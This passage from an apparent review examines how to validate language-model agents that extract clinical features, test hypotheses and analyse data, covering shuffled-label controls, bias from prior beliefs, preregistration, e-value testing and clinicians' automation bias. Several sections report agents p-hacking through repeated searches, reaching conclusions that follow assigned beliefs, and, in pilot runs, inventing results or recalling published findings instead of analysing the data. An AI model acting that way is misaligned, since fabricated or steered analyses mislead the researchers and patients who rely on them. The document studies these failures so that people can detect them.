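SNOW, a team of language-model agents, proposes features, extracts them from clinical notes and checks the results. Its developers first had clinicians do the same job by hand for 147 men with prostate cancer, recording details such as how much of each biopsy sample contained tumour. They then compared how well each set of features predicted whether the cancer would return within five years. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not, was 0.767 with SNOW's features and 0.762 with the clinicians'. In an earlier version of the analysis, the clinicians' features scored slightly higher, so the two are best treated as equal. SNOW took 12 hours and required five hours of clinician oversight, which was about a forty-eighth of the expert time the manual work took.

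Two sets of features can predict equally well even if one is less accurate. If SNOW misread the share of tumour in some biopsies, the AUC might hardly change, because other features, such as the tumour's grade, carry similar information. The error would do little harm in a risk score, but it would matter if another researcher later used that feature to select patients for a study. SNOW also produced features for 2,084 heart-failure patients from another hospital's database, and these predicted deaths better than features from other automated methods. No clinician had extracted features by hand for that group, so SNOW's features could not be checked against a clinician's.

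Severity is harder to validate because experts define it differently. In *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)* (Del Castillo Suero, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), agents searched the web for guidance on type 2 diabetes and wrote a four-level severity scale based on three documents. One was a guideline for children and adolescents, and another came from Novo Nordisk, a company that sells diabetes drugs. The scale included a body-mass criterion for children, although type 2 diabetes mostly affects adults. A diabetes specialist reviewing the sources would probably have objected to both the pediatric guideline and the Novo Nordisk document.

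The researchers similarly want experts to approve the sources, see where each threshold came from, settle conflicts between guidelines, confirm that the data contain what each criterion needs, and sign each version by name. They argue that these checks should happen along the way because a wrong threshold introduced early is hard to spot in the final output.

Other agents then applied the scale to 4,886 simulated patients, and the researchers compared the results with three published severity scores. The weighted kappas were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.32, all below the minimum of 0.61 that the researchers had set in advance. Stronger commercial models passed that minimum on two of the three scores in a sample of 200. But kappas between the published scores themselves ranged from 0.43 to 0.82, so an established score could also fail this test.

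To find out what the agents added, the researchers also turned the written scale into an ordinary program. The program put 68% of patients in the lowest level, while the agents put only 24% there. Del Castillo Suero and colleagues take the gap as a sign of clinical reasoning beyond fixed rules, but it could equally mean that the agents did not follow the scale. The survival results don't show which reading is right. Over five years, 96% of the agents' lowest group survived, compared with 93% of the program's. But death rates in the agents' two highest groups were almost the same, while half of the program's highest group died. These deaths were also simulated, so they follow the simulator's assumptions. By the published survival figures, about 24% of the 200 patients died within five years, compared with 10% of the 4,886. This difference is unexplained, since the researchers drew both samples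 at random from the same population.

### Repeating published studies

Gim, Gim and colleagues (2026) used published results as the reference for LATCH, the system they present in *An LLM-assisted framework for accelerated and verifiable clinical hypothesis testing*. A language model translates a written hypothesis into definitions of patients and variables, and conventional software runs the statistics. LATCH reproduced findings from 20 diabetes studies in 3 to 15 minutes each. It never shows patients' data to the model, and it produces a report of every step for a person to check. Gim's doctoral thesis on the system, *Development of an LLM Framework for Clinical Hypothesis Testing using Multimodal Data* (2026), describes human review as still essential. Someone also has to supply a well-specified question.

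The data were easier to work with than most hospital records. According to Gim's thesis, the 20 reproductions used NHANES, a national survey in which staff interview and examine Americans by a standard procedure. Its blood tests, unlike a hospital's, don't depend on what a doctor suspects. The results are therefore little evidence of how LATCH would handle the labelling problems that Ye and colleagues met.

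Reproducing a finding shows that the software built similar groups and ran a similar analysis, but it does not show that the finding is true. A confounded association, like the one between dietitian visits and blood sugar, would reappear in the same data, and so would a chance finding. Some of the 102 tests that Gim and colleagues ran extended earlier studies or addressed new questions. These tests are the most useful to a researcher, but the new questions have no published answers to compare with.

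### When the experts disagree

Chart review is the best of these references, but it has errors too. For *Weakly supervised temporal model for prediction of breast cancer distant recurrence*, three senior medical students read the charts of 1,519 patients to decide whether breast cancer had come back elsewhere in the body. Their average agreement was 0.81. Two oncologists then removed the patients whose recurrence status was uncertain, leaving 894 as the reference. The automated method had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%, but it was not tested on the uncertain cases, where a researcher would most need to know how it performs.

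Reviewers' mistakes can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and reviewers catch 90 of them but wrongly add 45 of the other 900. The reference standard then contains 135 cases. A model that labels every patient correctly will match only 90 of those, so its measured sensitivity will be 67%. Mistakes can also make a model look better than it is. A model and a reviewer may both be misled by the same note, such as one that records a symptom the patient misremembered, and their shared mistake will count as agreement.

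Some disagreements cannot be resolved from the record. In Schuemie and colleagues' tests, both people and models did poorly on hepatitis A, most likely because the data showed that doctors had ordered a hepatitis panel but not the results. Adding reviewers would not supply the missing results, so it would be more honest to let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and to report how often they did. A team can at least measure how often reviewers disagree by having two people label each chart without seeing the other's answer or the model's. Palacios and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no written guideline for their labels and no figure for agreement, so it is unclear how many of the 14 disputes over severity would also have arisen between two clinicians.

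### Familiar cases and other hospitals

Palacios and colleagues tried five prompts on the 183 labelled periods and reported the one that scored best on those same periods, so some of its lead will be luck. If five prompts were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 83% on average in a test of that size. Real prompts make overlapping errors, so the gain from picking the best one is usually smaller. Palacios and colleagues call 84% an upper bound and report that the difference between their top two prompts could be chance. Schuemie and colleagues and Aldeia and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on patients they had set aside.

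Records from patients set aside for testing still reflect the habits of the hospital they came from. None of these studies compared the same phenotyping system with chart review at one hospital and then at another, so how well the results hold at other hospitals is largely unknown. The nearest evidence, from Ye and colleagues' study, is discouraging. The system that did best on simulated records had an F1 of 0.99 on those records and 0.64 on the North Carolina records, although both databases used the same standard format. The drop might be smaller between two real hospitals than between simulated and real data, but this result is still a reason for caution about MOSAIC, which has been tested only on simulated patients.

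Local arrangements can cause a system to fail in ways its developers would not expect. At Texas Children's Hospital, 43 of the 108 patients on trofinetide had no order for it in the hospital's medication table, because a specialty pharmacy supplied the drug. Palacios and colleagues discovered this and searched the notes as well. The Rett clinic's notes are unusually complete, because visits last at least an hour and doctors use standard templates. A hospital with shorter notes might miss similar patients if it used the same method. The researchers expect the pipeline to extend to other institutions "by configuration alone", but have not tried it.

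A model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, falls when the disease is rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 82% of flagged patients will be true cases at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only 27% will be at a general practice where 2% have it. A PPV measured at one site is therefore a poor guide to another, and a hospital adopting the model needs to review some of its own charts.

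### Correcting a large count with a small sample

A few hundred charts can be enough if the aim is to estimate how many patients have a condition. Suppose a model labels 1,800 of 10,000 records, or 18%, as cases. Researchers draw 400 of the 10,000 at random, and experts review them. The experts find 20 patients whom the model wrongly labelled as cases and 8 cases that it missed. In the sample, then, the model's count is 12 too high, which is 3% of 400. Subtracting this from the model's overall rate gives the corrected estimate:

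18% − (20 − 8) ÷ 400 = 15%

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It takes most of its information from the model's labels and uses the experts' labels to measure the model's error.

To find the uncertainty, we score each false positive in the sample as +1, each missed case as −1 and each correct label as 0. The average score is 0.03, and the variance is 28 ÷ 400 − 0.03², or about 0.069. Dividing the variance by the 400 charts gives 0.000173. The model's rate, based on 10,000 records, adds only 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.000015. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.0137, and 1.96 times that is 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 18%.

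If the researchers had used only the 400 charts, they would have found 60 cases, also 15%, but with an interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. They would have needed about 680 charts to match the precision of the combined method. At the $100 per chart that Schuemie and colleagues quote, the model saves about $28,000. The saving depends on the model's accuracy, and it mislabelled 7% of the sample. If it had mislabelled more than about one record in eight, the combined interval would have been wider than the one from the charts alone.

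The experts must review unflagged records too. If they had reviewed only flagged patients, they would have found that 28% were false positives and lowered the estimate from 18% to 13%, but they would not have found the roughly 200 cases the model missed among the other 8,200 records.

The sample also has to be random. A model might wrongly flag 2% of patients at one hospital and 8% at another, while missing 2% at both, with each hospital supplying half of the records. If the first hospital's charts are easier to obtain, a team might take all 400 from there. It would find 8 false positives and 8 missed cases, conclude that the model needs no correction, and report 18% with an interval of 16% to 20%, when the true figure is 15%. Reviewing more charts from the first hospital would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Choosing charts because they are short, recent or interesting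 can cause the same problem. Researchers may deliberately review more of one kind of record, such as flagged ones, as long as they choose at random within each kind and weight the results to match the full set.

The method corrects the total but not the individual labels. About 500 of the 1,800 flagged patients don't have the condition, and the experts identified only 20 of them. A team that wants to invite patients to a trial must still check each one. The correction also applies only to the model, prompt and records used for the 400-chart sample, so a hospital that switches to a newer model has to draw a new sample.

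## Controlled experiments: AI analysts given no real effect or a prior belief

Researchers can test whether an agent finds patterns that do not exist by giving it a negative control, which is data with no real effect. A random sample of charts cannot reveal this problem, though it can correct a case count. In related experiments, researchers give agents the same data but different beliefs about the answer, and check whether the conclusions follow the beliefs.

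### Shuffled labels in a blood cancer study

Roberts and colleagues ran a negative control on their agent, OpenScientist, with data on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that usually follows two early stages without symptoms. The agent studied gene activity in 99 samples and proposed four hypotheses, including that the decisive change comes between the two early stages and that the cancer advances when cells stop coping with misfolded proteins. The agent then tested all four on 162 samples from the Mayo Clinic, and on a second set of 162 in which the researchers had shuffled the labels for disease stage without telling the agent.

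In the real cohort, the agent found support for three hypotheses and counted 6,653 genes whose activity differed between stages. In the shuffled data, it counted 582 and found no support for those three hypotheses. Roberts and colleagues report in the abstract that the system distinguished true signal from randomised controls, but they write in the discussion that some hypotheses "remained statistically supported" in randomised data. The detailed results do not identify these hypotheses, so readers cannot tell how serious the failure was.

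The agent rejected the remaining hypothesis, about the decisive change, in both datasets. In the real cohort, 615 genes changed between healthy cells and the first early stage, and 268 between the first and second. In the shuffled data, the counts were 112 and 27. Roberts and colleagues interpret the matching order as replication of a real biological insight, but shuffled labels carry no biological signal to replicate, and two numbers fall in the same order half the time by chance. The match could even indicate that the order in the real cohort is an artefact of group size. Shuffling leaves the number of patients in each stage unchanged, so if group size affects how many genes pass the test, the same order would appear in both datasets. The agent may still have been right about the real cohort, but the shuffled data cannot support its conclusion.

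The agent did notice that the signal in the shuffled data was 6.9 times weaker. It suspected a fault in the data processing and recommended reanalysing the data with another method to recover the signal. Roberts and colleagues regard this as a form of quality control. The suspicion was useful, but in a hypothesis loop the recommendation would lead to another search through noise.

One shuffled dataset also cannot show how often the agent reports an effect that does not exist. A typical OpenScientist run costs less than $10, so a team could repeat the test on 100 shuffles for under $1,000 and count the false claims.

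### Blank scans

Shuffling tests whether a search produces false findings, but it can miss mistakes in how an agent reads the data. Roberts and colleagues found several of these mistakes in ten runs on 325 people from a dementia study. The researchers wanted to know which blood marker best predicted a positive brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The agent classified people with blank scan results as negative, counted duplicate records as separate people, and took its cut-off for a positive scan from the literature instead of using the study's own. It also applied its conclusions to the whole cohort, although it had data only on people who had undergone a confirmatory scan.

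The researchers found these errors by rerunning the analysis and auditing the results. They then told the agent how to treat missing values, fixed the cut-off and removed the duplicates. The final run identified the same best marker as an independent analysis by people. The audit depended on knowing this particular study. An outside statistician might have spotted the duplicates, but would have had little reason to object to a published cut-off. The runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but any model would still need to be given the study's cut-off.

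*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes whether an analyst is able to find the truth from whether something other than the evidence shapes its conclusion. Reading a blank as zero is a failure of ability, but a repeated search can produce false findings even if the agent carries out every step correctly.

### Ten attempts at a null result

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tested eleven language models on experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They randomly assigned an imaginary treatment in real databases, so every significant result was false. Each model analysed 240 experiments and had ten rounds for each one. In each round, it could change the background variables it adjusted for, and it then saw the estimated effect and the P value. At the end, it told a fictional product team whether the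 treatment had worked.

On average, 11.1% of the experiments ended in a false positive (9.6% to 12.5%, depending on the model), compared with the 5% a valid test would produce. He and colleagues describe this as a doubling, but the models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, already had a false-positive rate of 7.5%. The search raised that rate by about half, adding some 95 false findings in 2,640 experiments. The gap between 7.5% and 5% may be due to chance if all eleven models analysed the same 240 random assignments.

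Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The models' rate was lower because ten analyses of one randomised experiment mostly agree, and because the models could change only the adjustments. An agent that works on patient records can also change the exposure, the outcome, the subgroup and the follow-up period, so its false-positive rate could be much higher. The four databases in this test covered racing drivers, classified advertisements, Amazon products and people who rate beer, so the exact percentages don't apply to medicine.

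He and colleagues then changed when the models saw the data. They divided each experiment's participants into ten batches, and the model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. The result then counted permanently, and the model could use what it had learned only to improve its analysis of later batches. The false-positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%, averaging 6.8%, about the same as with no search. To check that the order of events was responsible, the researchers ran all the analyses that the models had written under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant. The rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

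The usual way to make a search safe is to set some data aside for it. When He and colleagues used three of the ten batches for the search and the other seven for the estimate, the estimate was 2% to 7% less precise than with no adjustment. The batch rule avoids this loss because every participant contributes to the estimate. However, the proof that its estimates are unbiased depends on random assignment. A hospital could release old records to an agent in batches, which would limit the damage from searching, but the confounding in those records would remain.

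### Coffee, immigration and belief

Unlike the previous experiment, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave its agents an opinion before they analysed the data. Each agent received a short description of itself as a scientist with a firm view, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No agent was told to find a particular result. Each then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its finding.

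The experiment covered four questions on which published researchers disagree: whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether public support for welfare changes with immigration, whether teenagers' mental health suffers from social media, and whether body weight is related to the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. The coffee data came from NHANES, the American health survey. For each question, 20 agents were given one view and 20 were given the opposing view, for a total of 160 analyses. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

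On all four questions, the agents' conclusions followed their beliefs. Agents that favoured coffee reported better effects on health than agents that opposed it. Agents that believed that social media is harmful or that the bacteria are important reported larger effects than sceptical agents did. On immigration, agents on one side tended to find that it reduces support for welfare, and agents on the other that it increases support. Forty-two human research teams had analysed the same survey, and the gap between the agents' two averages was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. But the agents' results differed by 5.7 on the Z scale, where about 2 is enough for statistical significance, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

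Miao and colleagues also ran a negative control in which they shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which should remove any link with welfare attitudes. The gap between the two sides shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. By that measure, about 40% of the original disagreement could arise with no real effect in the data.

According to the logs, the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened from round to round as each side tried different analyses, and again when the agents picked their final model. An agent from each side found that immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that the countries differed in other ways and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. This adjustment is sensible, and a reviewer would probably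 approve of it, but the agent thought of it in response to a result that went against its view.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a much weaker effect of belief. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Describing the hypothesis to the agent as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to the results. Encouraging the agent to look for support had a large effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that most openly invited a search for significance than with the most sceptical prompt.

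Differences in design can explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Miao and colleagues required 100 models from every agent, and their prompt reminded the agent of its perspective at the start of each round. They present their design as a test of belief alone, but those reminders are a stronger push than a passing remark. Their two sides also agreed in the first round, so a belief seems to distort results most when an agent has many chances to act on it. A hypothesis loop provides those chances, so a clinician who mentions in the prompt that vaccination probably helps, and then lets the loop run for ten cycles, comes close to reproducing the experiment's conditions.

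Fa and Culjak's demonstration with vitamin D and depression may be less informative than it appears, because their prompts specified much of the analysis as well as the desired result. They told one agent to produce an analysis in which people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and another to produce one with no such link. Both agents used NHANES data from 2017–2018, and each got the result it had been told to get. But the prompt also told the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, body weight and smoking, and told the second to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex.

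The two results also conflict less than the conclusions do. For each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 27. The second agent found a score 0.005 points higher for the same increase, with an uncertainty range from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis can't rule it out, and both estimated effects are tiny. Still, the demonstration shows that a user can ask for a particular conclusion and get a respectable analysis that supports it.

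### What reviewers could not see

Miao and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.4, check all 160 of their analyses for errors so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 137 (86%), at similar rates for both sides of each question. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis in 31 of the 40 cases (78%).

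A pass meant that a competent researcher could defend the method, which is far from showing that the conclusion was true. The reviewers saw corrected work, because another agent had already looked for errors in each analysis and repaired its statistical method where necessary. They were also told not to fail an analysis for a weakness that any reasonable study of the same data would share, which rules out most objections about confounding. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

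The reviewers also could not have detected the search. Each received a summary of one analysis, with its outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical model, much as a reader of a published paper would. The summary omitted the other 99 models, so it could have come from an agent that ran only one analysis. A more qualified reviewer would not have helped, because the missing information was about what the agent had done before it wrote the report.

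Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full transcripts, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected about 22% of analyses from agents whose prompts were neutral or only stated an opinion, but 53% to 57% from agents encouraged to look for support. The transcripts were also necessary to catch agents that invented their results or recalled the published findings on the referees instead of analysing the data. Both had happened in pilot runs. The analyses that passed still leaned toward what the prompt had asked for, because an auditor that can reject a bad analysis has much less to object to when the agent picks a defensible one for its result.

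Part of the search may also happen before the analysis begins. When a model labels patients from their notes, the resulting data depend on which model and prompt wording someone chooses. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied this in the social sciences, with 18 models, 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models of the time, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by hiding a real effect than by creating a false one. Someone who wanted a false positive could get one for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few reworded prompts.

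Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives at around 10%, versus 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Correcting the model labels with the human ones reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A clinical team should therefore report which prompts and models it tried for labelling, as well as which analyses it ran.

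### The m-value

If an agent can easily run 100 analyses, so can a reviewer. Miao and colleagues use such repeated analyses to measure how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data would give. They call this measure the m-value, for "multiverse".

To calculate it, a reviewer gives many agents the same data and question, some with opposing beliefs and some with none, and logs every analysis they try. An AI reviewer removes those with serious errors. The m-value then compares the reported result with the rest:

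m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose the agents produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of dietitian visits and blood sugar, and only 12 (1.2%) find a rise in HbA1c at least as large as the one in the report. The m-value is twice that share, or 0.024. Whereas a P value measures how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work and the analysis had been fixed, the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If researchers chose among acceptable analyses at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

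Miao and colleagues tried this on the immigration studies done by human teams. After review, 4,392 agent analyses remained as the reference. The middle 95% of their results ran from a strongly negative effect (a Z of −5.3) to a significantly positive one (2.9). Of 897 results that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, which Miao and colleagues consider consistent with selective reporting. Another explanation is that the human teams used methods the agents did not use. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that appeared in none of the agents' analyses.

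A set of reference analyses costs about $100 and can be reused for every paper on the same question, so journals could afford to require it. But the m-value depends on which agents, beliefs and prompts the reviewer chooses, so two reviewers can get different values. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with another company's model, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the results.

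A more serious limitation is that the m-value measures whether a result is typical, and typical results can be wrong. The useless vaccine, for example, seems to save lives because only survivors receive a fifth dose. If 980 of 1,000 agent analyses group patients by their final dose count, they will find a large benefit, while the 20 that update the count over time will find none. A researcher who correctly reports no benefit would then get an m-value of 0.04 and look suspicious, while the false claim would look ordinary. The review step should remove the 980 faulty analyses, but trained researchers routinely make this mistake, and a model that has learned from their papers may accept it as standard practice.

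### Fixing the plan first

Preregistration is meant to prevent a selective search. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results, so that readers can tell a planned test from a later discovery. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that these experiments need a registered plan because they lack the expense that used to discourage people from trying many versions of a traditional experiment. The paper is responding to Horton and colleagues, who saw little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar case for publicly registering the hypotheses that agents generate, because automated loops could produce confirmations faster than peer reviewers can assess them.

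Because patient records already exist, a researcher can run the analysis privately, see what works and then register it as a plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* partly addresses this with a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. This relies on researchers keeping count and answering honestly.

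*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a commitment that is harder to evade. The researcher finalises the prompts and analysis on current models, registers them along with the criteria for eligible future models, and then runs the study on the first eligible model released. The researcher cannot tune the prompts to that model because it does not exist yet at registration.

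One study tested whether false results carry over from one model to another, using two questions with known answers. The first was how many scientific peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, assumed to be none. For the second, a model read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. When a combination of model and prompt gave a false result, the same prompt failed to repeat it on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test, six of seven false results failed to carry over to a newly released model.

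The figure for the diaries is less impressive than it seems, because much of the apparent protection could be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time in a sample of 100 pairs. A model that was only guessing would reach 53% about three times in ten and, when tested again, would fall short about seven times in ten. This is less of a problem for the reviews, because the true share there is zero.

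A plan of this kind requires waiting weeks or months for the next model, and about a quarter of the false results still got through. It also protects only against tuning the model. If an agent has already searched the patient data for a promising subgroup, a new model that labels the same patients in the same way will find that subgroup again. To guard against this, a hospital has to keep some patients' records from the agent until the plan is fixed.

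Compulsory registration need not discourage unexpected discoveries, though some researchers worry that it would, as long as researchers report such discoveries as unplanned and test them on other patients. The larger weakness is that the registered plan can itself be wrong. Someone could register a comparison of HbA1c by number of dietitian visits, follow the plan exactly and still wrongly conclude that dietitians do harm.

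### Recording every hypothesis

Preregistration depends on knowing how many hypotheses were proposed, and a registry can keep that count. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) builds one for agents in materials science. The agent must log every hypothesis it proposes, along with the probability it assigns to the hypothesis being true, and it cannot delete entries. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported if its probability is 80% or more, and as refuted if it is 20% or less. Hypotheses that it can't test further become dormant, with a stated reason.

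In one run, an agent entered 16 hypotheses in a registry about why certain crystals take the form they do, and settled every one. An agent without the registry spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. A reader of the first agent's log could see which hypotheses it had abandoned and why. In a clinical loop, the log would also give the number of tests, which a multiple-testing correction requires. OpenScientist needed a log like this, since Roberts and colleagues list among its faults that it made no such correction across its ten cycles.

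However, the agent assigns the probabilities and interprets the evidence itself. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs, every hypothesis that started above 70% was eventually marked as supported. They acknowledge that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested the hypotheses it rated as likely hard enough. Miao and colleagues' results give reason to take the second possibility seriously, because an agent with a firm belief could fill in such a log faithfully and still keep that belief. The evidence so far comes from a small number of runs, none of them on patients.

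A registry costs little to run, but it needs to cover everything a team does, because if the team logs only its tenth run, readers of the log can't tell that there were nine others.

### Sequential tests with POPPER

POPPER, the system that converts a series of tests into a single verdict, approaches the same problem differently. It lets the agent keep testing indefinitely but takes each additional test into account in the verdict. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The user supplies a hypothesis, such as "this gene regulates the production of that protein". One agent derives a measurable prediction that should hold if there were no such effect, and designs a test to refute that prediction. A separate check rejects tests that have little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent runs the test on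 existing data and obtains a P value.

POPPER converts each P value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. The formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.5, e is 0.5 divided by the square root of p. If there is no effect, an e-value averages no more than 1, like the return on a fair or losing bet. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however they choose their bets and whenever they stop. So if POPPER accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, its false-positive rate stays at or below 5%.

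Huang and colleagues' example is whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that helps direct the immune system. The multipliers below follow from the formula.

| Test | P value | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
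| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with differences in immunity? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no P value, but the published total of 30.78 fits the formula only if that attempt also halved the running total. This penalty is sensible because without it an agent could abandon unpromising tests without lowering its total.

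Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, not the hypothesis itself. The first test found no sign of what the hypothesis predicted, but this only halved the running total, and a later success made up for it. A biologist might have given that first failure more or less weight, depending on how good the binding data were.

POPPER evaluated hypotheses about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did, in about a tenth of the time. Its flexibility means that it needs strong evidence. A single test would be sufficient only with a P value of about 0.0006 or lower, and a P value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the running total of evidence by only 2.2. As a result, the evidence for real but modest effects will often fall short of the threshold.

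The 5% guarantee depends on conditions that are easily violated with patient records. Each test must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, and the agent must choose the test before seeing the data it will be run on. Huang and colleagues achieve this by drawing on many separate datasets. A hospital with one table of 6,000 patients would have to run the fifth test on the same people as the first. The model's training must also be independent of the data, which is doubtful for a public survey like NHANES that appears in thousands of papers.

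Another condition is that if the hypothesis is false, every "no effect" statement that POPPER tests must be true. Suppose the hypothesis is that dietitian visits make blood sugar worse. An agent might reason that if visits do no harm, patients with more visits should have the same HbA1c as the rest. But their HbA1c is higher, because doctors refer patients whose diabetes is getting worse. POPPER would repeatedly reject the "no effect" statement, and the total would soon pass 20. Fa and Culjak point to a mistake of this kind in Huang and colleagues' own examples, where the system took a genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence that a gene regulates something it does not. The system relies on a language model to judge whether each test bears on the hypothesis, which in the dietitian example requires knowing why doctors make referrals.

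## Experiments on reviewers: how well clinicians catch a model's errors

A clinician who knows why doctors refer patients to dietitians could catch POPPER's mistake, but only by questioning the output. People often accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Researchers measure it in doctors by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

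In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The comparison does not include unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

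*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on complex written cases, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

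### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

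Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so being free to ignore it did not protect them. The course did not prevent the harm either. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

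Neither this trial nor the mammography experiment shows whether doctors with bad advice do worse than doctors with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect advice made participants less accurate than with no advice.

Doctors also miss problems that a system fails to flag. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. A reviewer of an automated study could similarly assume that the data are complete because the system did not warn that any were missing.

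In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Explanation formats

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help doctors notice its mistakes, with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The others received its output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place and did not plant any.

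Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Seeing a single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and seeing a list of diagnoses by 2.5, but chance could explain both gains. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

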